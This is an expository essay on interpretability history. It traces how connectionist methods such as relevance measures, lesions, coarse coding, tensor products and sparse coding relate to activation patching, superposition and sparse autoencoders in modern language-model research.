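Calculating this exactly for 1,000 units requires running the whole training set another 1,000 times. Mozer and Smolensky therefore imagined a gate α on each unit, which multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches other units. The unit works normally when α is 1 and has no effect when α is 0, so relevance is the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. If the error changes along a straight line between those values, its slope at α = 1 is enough to calculate the difference:

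ρ ≈ −∂E/∂α, at α = 1

A form of backpropagation gives these slopes for all units together. The gates stay at 1 throughout, so nobody actually removes a unit.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose a hidden unit contributes 8 to a logistic output unit with a bias of −3, and the correct output is 1. The total input is 5 and the output is 0.993. Removing the hidden unit lowers the output to 0.047, so the unit's true relevance is about 0.95 if the error is the distance from the correct output. The straight-line estimate is only 0.05, because the output is close to its maximum and weakening the hidden unit slightly barely changes it.

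Using the squared error makes this worse. Its slope also depends on the remaining error, which is already tiny, so the estimate falls to 0.0007 when the true value is 0.91. Mozer and Smolensky noticed this and measured relevance with the unsquared error, although they trained with the squared one. In one of their networks, one hidden unit handled a general rule and another a single exception. The unsquared error gave these units average relevances of 1.49 and 0.17, while the squared error wrongly ranked the exception unit slightly higher.

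In another test, four input units had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct output. The first unit was enough to solve the task, but training also gave the second and third substantial weights. Exact relevance was 5.36 for the first unit and close to zero for the others. Estimated relevance was much lower for the first unit, at 0.46, but it was also close to zero for the others, so both measures identified the same unit.

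Mozer and Smolensky then repeatedly removed the least relevant unit and retrained the network. In one task, the network used seven features to tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones, and either of two pairs of features was enough. When they cut the inputs to two, one of these pairs remained in all 100 runs. Choosing two features at random would succeed 9.5% of the time, since two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient.

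Removing a hidden unit often left performance acceptable even before retraining. A low relevance therefore doesn't prove that a unit does nothing, because other units may compensate for its loss. Segee (1991) later set each weight to zero in turn in networks that calculated a sine. Networks trimmed by Mozer and Smolensky's technique tolerated this just as well as untrimmed networks with considerably more weights. Segee also found that keeping a separate relevance estimate for each unit was unnecessary.

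### Removal and substitution

Setting an activation to zero removes the unit's signal. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value the same unit takes on another input. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, saves an activation from one run, and inserts it into the other. If the model's answer changes to match the sentence the activation came from, the activation carried information the model uses to choose the answer.

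Removal and substitution can give opposite results. Suppose an output unit should come on for the plural verb "see" and stay off for the singular "sees". It has a bias of −8 and receives input from two hidden units. Unit N is 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and its weight to the output is 6. Unit C is always 1, and its weight is 5. The output unit's activation is then:

| Change to the network | Singular subject | Plural subject |
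|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Set N to 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Set N to its average, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take N from the other sentence | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Set C to 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Take C from the other sentence | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Setting C to zero makes the network choose the wrong verb after a plural subject, although C's activation is constant and so carries no information about the subject. Mozer and Smolensky said a bias could replace such a unit. Substituting C's activation from the other sentence has no effect, so patching correctly excludes C. Setting N to zero after a singular subject also has no effect, because N is already zero. A researcher who tested only singular sentences this way would conclude that N doesn't matter, but patching shows that it matters after both singular and plural subjects.

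The choice between removal and patching depends on the question. Removal tests whether the network needs a unit at all, and it does need C. Patching tests whether a unit carries the difference between two particular inputs, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If two sentences differed in both tense and number, it would be unclear which difference the unit carries.

Patching every component of a large language model separately is expensive, just as calculating exact relevance was in 1988. Attribution patching estimates the results from a gradient. If a component has activation a on the original input and a′ on the other, and m is the output being measured, the estimate is

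change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This needs one forward run on each input and one backward run for all the components together.

Mozer and Smolensky's measure is a special case of this formula. Their gate multiplies the activation a, so by the chain rule the slope of the error with respect to the gate is a times its slope with respect to the activation. Their estimate is therefore

ρ ≈ −a × ∂E/∂a = (0 − a) × ∂E/∂a

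Mozer and Smolensky's method is attribution patching with the error as the measured output and zero as the substitute activation. Because the two methods share a formula, both underestimate a component's effect when later units are close to their maximum. The newer method adds the activation from a second input, which lets researchers test what information a component carries. Mozer and Smolensky also mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for individual connections.

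### How new causal methods were

Mueller and colleagues write that in the 1990s and early 2000s, "interest in causal methods based on interventions had not yet been established". They explain that networks were often small or simple enough to understand directly. They date the first hints of the current wave of causal work to 2017 and 2018, when researchers changed activations or forced neurons on and off. They credit a 2020 paper by Vig and others with popularizing such work.

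Mueller and colleagues' own definition of a causal measurement makes the earlier claim hard to defend. They measure a component's importance by its indirect effect, which is the output with the component's normal activation minus the output after a researcher sets that activation to another value, which can be zero. When that value is zero and the output is the network's error, the indirect effect is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance with the sign reversed. Mueller and colleagues cite *Skeletonization* in the same paragraph, but only as a way of pruning a network until a person can interpret it by hand. Mozer and Smolensky also wanted to use relevance to understand what units do, as in their test of the rule and the exception.

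Guest and colleagues' survey includes other studies, from the 1990s and early 2000s, in which researchers damaged networks to model dyslexia, aphasia, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. The explanation about size doesn't fit Hinton and Shallice's network, either. Plaut and Shallice wrote that the principles behind its success were little understood, which is why they ran so many further simulations.

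Most of the damage studies aimed to explain patients' errors, and researchers judged a lesion by whether it made the network produce similar ones. They rarely used lesions to trace which units performed which step of a computation. The studies described here removed or disturbed parts of a network, but none replaced a unit's activation with its value on a chosen second input. Researchers were already interested in interventions, but systematic tests of the information each component carried came later.

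### The microprocessor

A precise intervention can still lead to a poor explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an Atari games console, which engineers already understand completely. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), the chip has 3,510 transistors, and Jonas and Kording treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

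In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. A transistor is a switch used in general operations such as addition, so a game may fail without it only because that game needs a particular operation. By the reasoning of many lesion studies, though, the transistor would be specialised for that game. The other neuroscience methods they tried also gave results that looked like those from real brains, but none revealed how the chip works.

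A microprocessor may be too unlike a brain for a fair comparison. Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop it from working, whereas NETtalk and Mozer and Smolensky's networks often kept working after similar damage. Games are also poor equivalents of psychological tasks. An experimenter would normally choose tasks that differ in one respect, such as singular and plural sentences, but Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in many. Comparing a program that adds with one that only copies data might have led the analysts to the adding circuit.

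These replies limit the conclusion but don't remove the problem. Jonas and Kording could record and change anything in the chip, which made it easier to study than a brain in several ways, but standard analyses still didn't explain it. Lesions are also more informative when the researcher has a hypothesis about the mechanism. Removing unit B from the symmetry detector makes it misclassify particular strings, and the interpretation of the network's weights predicts exactly which ones. Without that prediction, the researcher would know only that B matters for some strings. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the general strategy of testing methods on systems that researchers already understand fully, even trivial ones.

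### Checking ablation and patching

Interpretability researchers now use this strategy too. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits, and one of its models is a small transformer that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Attribution methods were among the best across the benchmark, so their gradient estimates can be useful despite the errors.

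Calculating the gradient at several points between the two activations, instead of only at the original one, reduces those errors. For the hidden unit with a true relevance of 0.95, the slope at full strength gave an estimate of 0.05, while the average slope at four evenly spaced points, with the gate at 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, gives 0.96. A researcher can also use the quick estimate to choose the most promising components and then patch them to measure their effects exactly.

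When nobody knows a model's mechanism, researchers can test a proposed circuit as Gao and colleagues did, by checking whether the circuit can do the task alone and whether the model needs it. Most early lesion studies tested only whether the network needed the damaged part. Freezing the rest of a model at its average activations avoids some of the disruption caused by setting them to zero, but it can still create states that never normally occur, such as the value of 0.5 for unit N.

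Removing units one at a time can miss redundancy. If two units can each keep an output close to 1, removing only one has little effect, so both look unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 search for the most damaging combination of removals would probably remove both and expose the mistake. That search and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests of written rules on new text are harder to pass than a measurement of damage on a few chosen examples, because they give a wrong account of the model more opportunities to fail.

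## Theories of how many concepts can share the same units

Removing one unit can disturb several of a network's abilities at once if the unit helps represent several things. Some connectionists worked out why a network might use the same units to represent different things, and how much it could store before its patterns became impossible to tell apart. Explanations of language models now use much of the same mathematics.

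### Coarse coding

In their chapter on distributed representations, Hinton and colleagues consider how to represent the position of a dot on a plane with units that are either on or off. One scheme uses a group of units for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one. It needs few units, but it fails when there are two dots. If the units for x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are on, the dots could be at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), or at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). This ambiguity about which values belong together is called the binding problem.

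A second scheme divides the plane into small zones and gives each zone its own unit. This solves the binding problem but needs many units, since 100 units make a 10 × 10 grid that distinguishes only ten positions along each side. It also wastes most of each unit's capacity, because a unit that is on 1% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a unit that is on half the time.

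Coarse coding makes the zones larger and lets them overlap, so each dot turns on many units. As the dot moves, the pattern changes whenever it enters or leaves a zone. With 100 circular zones scattered at random over a square with sides of 1, a dot that crosses the middle of the square changes the pattern about 37 times if the zones have a radius of 0.1, and about 67 times if the radius is 0.2. Each unit is then less specific about the dot's position, but the combination of active units is more specific. For n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, Hinton and colleagues derive

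accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)

An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes its representation 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate.

Coarse coding works only if few features are present at once. When dots crowd together, each zone contains several, and different arrangements turn on the same units. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues advise making the zones about as wide as the distance between dots that appear together. Coarse coding also gives neighbouring dots similar effects on the rest of the network, so it suits tasks where neighbours need similar treatment.

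What each unit responds to can also determine whether the next layer can use the code. In one of their examples, a single output unit must turn on for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". This is impossible if the code has one unit for each letter in each position. Together, the two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so the words' combined input to the output unit equals the non-words' combined input. The words therefore can't both be above the threshold while the non-words are both below it.

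### Concepts as directions

Coarse coding still describes each unit by what activates it. In a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's (1986) edited collection, Paul Smolensky proposed describing the whole pattern of activity across units instead. In his account, the directions in state space that correspond to concepts need not line up with the axes of single units.

For example, let a network with two units represent "cat" by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "dog" by (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles and have length 1. If "cat" is present with strength 2 and "dog" with strength 1, the activations are

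2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

Recovering a concept's strength takes both activations. Each activation is multiplied by the matching component of the concept's direction, and the products are added. This dot product is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 for "cat" and −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 for "dog".

If every later unit only adds up its weighted inputs, describing the network in terms of concepts is as accurate as describing it in terms of units, because the two descriptions are different coordinates for the same calculation. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, lists what breaks this equivalence: nonlinear units, damage to particular units, and learning rules that act on individual connections.

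The two-unit network illustrates the first two. "Dog" alone gives the activations (−0.6, 0.8). A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero turns these into (0, 0.8), which gives dot products of 0.64 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat", falsely indicating that a cat is also present. Damage is worse, because removing the first unit when only "cat" is present leaves (0, 0.6), which gives a higher dot product for "dog" (0.48) than for "cat" (0.36).

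Some layers in a transformer apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. According to Barez and colleagues, no operation gives this status to the individual axes of the running total passed between layers, so concepts there may lie in any direction. The hypothesis that directions represent concepts is well supported for some concepts, since adding a direction to a model's activations can change what the model writes about. But there is also substantial evidence of representations that no single direction describes well.

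### Binding with tensor products

Adding the directions for concepts does not preserve who did what. The sum of "dog" and "cat" is the same whether the dog chases the cat or the cat chases the dog. Smolensky began his work on tensor products in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism on this point.

His method gives each role, such as chaser, its own vector. To bind a word to a role, it multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and puts the products in a table called the tensor product. The table for a whole sentence is the sum of the tables for its bindings.

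In this example, "dog" is (1, 1), "cat" is (1, −1), the chaser role is (0.6, 0.8) and the chased role is (0.8, −0.6). The tables for "the dog chases the cat" are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as chaser, row 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dog as chaser, row 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cat as chased, row 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Cat as chased, row 2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum, row 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum, row 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

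The dot product of each row of the sum with the chaser role gives the vector for the chaser. The first row gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 and the second gives −0.12 + 1.12 = 1, so the result is (1, 1), the vector for "dog". The same calculation with the chased role gives (1, −1), the vector for "cat". If the animals swap roles, the second row becomes (0.2, −1.4), so the two sentences have different representations even though both use every unit.

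The recovery is exact here because the role vectors are at right angles. If the chased role were (1, 0), its dot product with the chaser role would be 0.6, and reading out the chaser would give "dog" plus 0.6 times "cat". Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. A different readout vector, (0, 1.25), removes it because its dot product is 1 with the chaser role and 0 with the chased role. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so there can be no more roles than role units.

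Beyond that limit, the representation deteriorates gradually. Smolensky calculated that when the role vectors point in random directions in N dimensions, the average size of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.008 for 10,000. Together, the intrusions become as large as the right answer after about 13 bindings with 100 dimensions and 126 with 10,000. He considered this estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of the errors, whereas real errors have both signs and partly cancel.

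Smolensky's tensor product method needs many units, since 100 units for words and 100 for roles require 10,000 for their products. He proved that a network can hold structured information in overlapping patterns, but a designer builds the tensor products, and he didn't find them in a trained network. He thought explaining trained networks would require this kind of mathematics, because merely observing them had proved "woefully inadequate".

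### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists found a related property, called mixed selectivity, in recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Many neurons there respond to combinations of variables, such as a particular picture during a particular task, and are hard to label. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that mixed selectivity helps the brain compute.

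Their argument applies to the problem of "wig" and "leg". A network can solve it with an added unit that comes on only when "w" and "i" occur together. If the output unit has weights of −1 from "w", −1 from "i" and 3 from the new unit, the total is 1 for "wig", 0 for "leg" and −1 for each non-word, so a threshold of −0.5 separates the words from the non-words. A unit that only added its inputs from "w" and "i" wouldn't help, because the output unit can already do that, so the new unit's response to the combination has to differ from the sum of its responses to the parts.

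Such units increase the number of dimensions that the activity patterns occupy. There are 16 ways to divide the four strings into two groups. A single output unit can learn 14 of them from the letter units alone, and all 16 with the additional unit. Rigotti and colleagues used this kind of count to estimate the dimensionality of recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys performed the task correctly and fell when they made mistakes. This links the mixed responses to correct performance, although the recordings alone don't show that the lower dimensionality caused the mistakes.

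High dimensionality can also make learning harder. Units that respond to specific combinations produce less similar patterns for related things, so a network may need more examples to learn what those things have in common.

### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Sharkey writes that neuroscientists had studied polysemantic neurons for years, usually calling the phenomenon mixed selectivity. In both neuroscience and neural network research, a researcher who looks for one simple cause of a unit's activity finds several, but the usual explanations differ.

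Mixed selectivity involves variables that the experimenter knows and controls, and their combination is useful to later neurons, whereas polysemanticity involves concepts with no apparent connection, such as cats and cars. Under Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity, changing the unit's activation must also affect the model's behaviour for both concepts, so recordings alone can't show that a unit is polysemantic.

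A unit can therefore have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic, and vice versa. The unit for "w" together with "i" has mixed selectivity but a single, clear meaning. An analyst who described it as one part "w" and one part "i" would miss the combination that solves the problem. Conversely, a polysemantic unit may respond to cats and cars only because the network has too few units to represent them separately.

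Rigotti and colleagues describe a population whose activity occupies more dimensions than the task has variables, whereas the superposition hypothesis says that a network has more features than dimensions. Both may be true of one network, which could compute many useful combinations of variables and then represent them in fewer units than there are combinations.

Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that such units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. In the two-unit network for "cat" and "dog", for example, each unit responds to both animals even though there are only two concepts to store.

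### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition can work if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. The smallest symmetrical case has three features and two units, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. A simple readout takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and sets negative results to zero:

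| Feature strengths | Dot products | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is perfect because the threshold removes the negative interference. When two are equally active, it returns only those two, but at half their strengths. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, it misses the weaker one. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, so no readout could distinguish this state from one with no active features.

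This matters more when the features are often active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when at least one is active, another is also active only about 1% of the time. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%. Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding also required sparse features, but its overlapping zones belonged to similar features, for which shared effects can be useful. In superposition, unrelated features can overlap, which makes their shared effects errors.

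In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and rebuild it with a thresholded readout. When features were often active together, the networks kept the most important and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had hidden units, sometimes in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The researchers had chosen the features, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has such a list for language models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis.

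### Sparse coding of natural images

Finding unknown features in superposition requires a method that learns both the directions and how active each one is. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published such a method for photographs in 1996. They wanted to know whether an efficient description of natural scenes would explain why neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations.

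Their method describes a small patch of an image, x, as a weighted sum of elements φᵢ, where each φᵢ is itself a small picture and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of it to use. It minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S grows with the size of a coefficient (one choice is its absolute value) and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The method alternates between searching for the best coefficients for each patch, with the elements held fixed, and adjusting the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error.

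After training on patches of natural scenes, most elements were short, oriented bars and edges, each confined to a small part of the patch. They closely resembled the stimuli that Hubel and Wiesel had found to activate neurons in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis of similar patches produces wavelike patterns that cover the whole patch. Representing an edge takes many of these patterns but only a few local elements, so the sparsity penalty favours the local elements.

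The resemblance suggests that the visual cortex may use a sparse code, but it doesn't prove this, since Sejnowski and Lehky's shading network also developed units that looked like edge detectors. In 1997, Olshausen and Field extended the approach to overcomplete sets, which have more elements than the image patch has dimensions. With an overcomplete set, many different sums reproduce the same patch exactly, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

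The triangle of features shows how the penalty helps. When the first two features are active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Suppose that coefficients can't be negative, S is the absolute value and λ is 0.1. Minimising the objective then gives coefficients of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which are much closer to the true strengths of 1, 1 and 0 than the simple readout's 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first two coefficients fall slightly short of 1 because lowering them a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

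### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues applied this idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one place in the model and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths, z. It then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, dᵢ:

z = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

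‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

This objective has the same two terms as Olshausen and Field's, and the set of directions is again overcomplete. Each direction usually has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, without making the code any sparser.

The largest technical change is in how the method finds the coefficients. Olshausen and Field searched for the best ones for each patch. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale to language models, so a sparse autoencoder learns to estimate them in a single step, with the weights W. The estimates are less accurate. In the triangle, the output of a unit that detects feature 1 should not depend on feature 2 when the two occur together, and likewise for feature 3. But v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), so a weighted sum that doesn't depend on feature 2 or feature 3 can't depend on feature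 1 either. No single thresholded sum can therefore give the right strength for every pair, although a search can.

The standard sparse autoencoder also doesn't allow negative feature strengths, whereas Olshausen and Field's coefficients could be negative. In the triangle, the first two features add up to −v₃, so a method that allowed negative coefficients would wrongly describe them as the third feature alone, with a strength of −1.

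Olshausen and Field could check their elements against recordings from animals, but nobody has an independent record of a language model's features. Researchers instead read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and change the feature's strength to see what the model does. Barez and colleagues recommend three causal tests, which check whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects are limited to that concept.

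By these standards, the early results were promising. Many features were much easier to interpret than individual units, and some changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from large models.

### Problems with the features

The objective's penalty on size shrinks feature strengths, as it did with the 0.9s in the triangle. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage by learning a separate threshold for each feature, or by keeping only the k strongest features, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

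Feature absorption is harder to fix. A language model might have one feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". If their directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, representing "short" with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41λ, and reproduce the activations equally well, by giving "short" a direction halfway between the two with a strength of 1.41. The feature for words that start with "s" then does not activate on "short", so anyone using it as a detector would get a false negative, even though the penalty is working as intended.

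Larger autoencoders split features. A feature for "bank" may divide usefully into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or less usefully into detectors for the bare word in different contexts. The right number of features is therefore unclear. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may hardly ever be active.

According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it on the same data from a different random start, although broader groups of related features are more stable. NETtalk's hidden units similarly varied between runs, but the instability is more damaging for sparse autoencoders, because researchers adopted them to make claims about individual features.

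Whether the true features can be recovered depends partly on how much their directions overlap. Theorems about sparse coding guarantee that the features can be recovered, except for their order and scale, when their directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of features can produce the same activations. Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

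### Negative results and replies

The most influential criticism came from a practical test. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. Linear probes are weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from their training data, where detectors built from autoencoder features did distinctly worse. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Sharkey called this publication the "straw that broke the camel's back" and wrote that the approach had entered a crisis. He has a stake in this because he works on parameter decomposition, which he offers as a possible successor.

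Barez and colleagues report that designs which rebuild activations more accurately don't reliably do better on practical tasks. Comparisons with random baselines have also weakened the claim that easily described features must reflect what a model has learned.

One reply is that these comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Barez and colleagues similarly recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring what a model represents, and supervised methods once the researcher has a particular concept in mind. This answers Smith and colleagues' result well, because detecting harmful requests is a task with a known target. It doesn't address absorption and instability, which also affect exploration.

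A second reply is that the approach is still producing useful methods. Transcoders use sparse features to reproduce what a layer does to its input, rather than to reconstruct activations at one point. Researchers use versions that span several layers to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. Even Sharkey praises this work and accepts that more progress is possible within the existing approach.

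Other researchers have tried to meet the theory's conditions by changing the model. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model together with its sparse autoencoder while forcing the feature directions towards right angles. Each set of activations then has a unique description in terms of features, and Barez and colleagues report that constraining a model's activations in this general way largely preserves its performance. However, the features belong to the altered model, and the original may have used different ones even if it performed similarly.

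## Histories of interpretability written by its researchers

The claim that nobody had established causal methods by the 1990s comes from one of several short histories that interpretability researchers have written since 2024. These researchers know the field well, and some helped build it, so their histories are an obvious place to look for a link with the connectionists. But each history also supports an argument about the field's present state or future, which affects what it includes.

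Mueller and colleagues wrote theirs for a survey that recommends causal methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, wanted to explain why researchers disagree about the word "mechanistic". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, used the history of psychology to sort the field's methods into two kinds. Sharkey was arguing that the field already has a paradigm. Barez and colleagues, a group of 27, open their survey of interpretability for AI safety with a few pages on its past. The five histories begin at very different dates:

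| History | Starts in | Draws on | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | 1986 | Research papers | Simulated brain damage, finite-state machines, fixed points |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | 2016, for language | Papers, forum posts, social media | Connectionism |
| Davies and Khakzar | Early 2010s | Research papers | Connectionism |
| Sharkey | 2012, with ideas from 1959 on | Papers, blog posts, his own impressions | Elman, most research on language models before 2021 |
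| Barez and colleagues | 1969 | Research papers | Most work between 1996 and 2014 |

### From rules to interventions

Mueller and colleagues describe how researchers responded as networks grew. In the 1980s, researchers could inspect a network by hand, sometimes with the help of a carefully designed dataset like Elman's. When networks became too large for this, researchers pruned them before inspecting them. In the 1990s, they wrote programs that extracted rules or decision trees from networks.

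A rule extractor turns a trained network into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the answer is yes". Suppose an output unit turns on when its total input is above zero. It has a bias of −4.5 and four inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 3 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and −4 for D. Without D, A and B together bring the total to 0.5, as do A and C, so either pair turns the unit on. B and C bring it only to −0.5, and D keeps the unit off regardless of the other inputs. The unit therefore turns on if A is present, D is absent, and at least one of B and C is present. A decision tree expresses the same rule as a sequence of questions, starting with whether A is present. An analyst can also build a tree without looking at the weights, by having the network classify many inputs and fitting the tree to its outputs.

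Rules stop being helpful when there are too many of them. If a unit with 20 equally weighted inputs turns on whenever at least ten of them are on, a list of simple rules needs one rule for each set of ten, or 184,756 in all. The description "at least ten of the 20" is much shorter, but it works only because the weights are equal. Mueller and colleagues write that beyond a certain size, the extracted rules and trees were no longer easy for people to understand.

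In Mueller and colleagues' account, visualisation came next. In the 2000s, researchers drew pictures of networks' inputs, outputs and activations to get ideas about what the networks had learned. After 2012, many researchers stopped building a small network for each study and began to analyse the same few large ones. These were much harder to understand, so fast methods became popular, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers turned to probes, which are classifiers trained to find, for example, parts of speech in a model's activations. A probe can find information that the model never uses, which Mueller and colleagues think probably encouraged the move to interventions.

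Network size convincingly explains why rule extraction declined, but it explains the history of the whole field less well, because older approaches continued after newer ones arrived. Sussillo and Barak published their search for fixed points in 2012, and researchers were still extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in 2017. Mueller and colleagues' history omits both, along with the simulated lesions.

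### The word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in the Circuits articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. Researchers in language processing had occasionally written of "mechanisms" earlier. Interpretability at the time mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers, and Olah has confirmed that he chose the term to set circuit analysis apart from them. Some of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they used the term prominently in reports on transformers. One 2021 report gave the first explicit definition, comparing the work to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

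This is one of the best-supported claims in the histories because it rests on the testimony of Olah, who chose the term. His explanation refers to a rival method of his own time and not to Hinton or Elman, so the new name is no evidence that he had forgotten the earlier work or meant to reject it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a network's weights or activations. The narrow cultural meaning covers research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, and the broad cultural meaning covers all research on AI interpretability, especially for language models.

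Whether the connectionists did mechanistic interpretability depends on how a historian defines it. Elman's plots of sentences as paths fit the broad technical definition but not the narrow technical definition, because he didn't change the network's activations to see the effect. Mozer and Smolensky's measure of relevance comes much closer to the narrow technical definition. Neither fits the narrow cultural definition, because the mechanistic interpretability community did not exist yet.

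Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the standard account of induction heads doesn't meet this definition, because it leaves out how the model detects a repeating pattern and how it turns the head's output into a prediction. The 1986 analysis of the symmetry detector comes close, because it traces any string through every weight to the answer.

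Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend that the field use "mechanistic" as philosophers of science do. In this sense, a mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts produce something by acting on each other. Williams and colleagues apply the label to any work with that aim, including work from outside Olah's community. Parity networks and circuits fit this meaning easily, but a map of fixed points is a harder case because it doesn't identify parts.

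Other definitions of mechanistic interpretability would include different studies. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ask researchers to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. This would include extracting a finite-state machine from a network, if the machine matches the network's internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a broad sense, the search for any mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour, from a restricted one tied to particular assumptions and methods. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community still has no shared formal definition of a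 mechanistic description. Historical research alone therefore can't settle who produced the first mechanistic study.

### Two communities and the complaints of reinvention

Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper is mostly about a split among people who study language models. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had been publishing analyses of neural networks since about 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and by 2020 a major conference in the field had a track for this work. These researchers used probes, studied single neurons and examined which words a model's attention connected.

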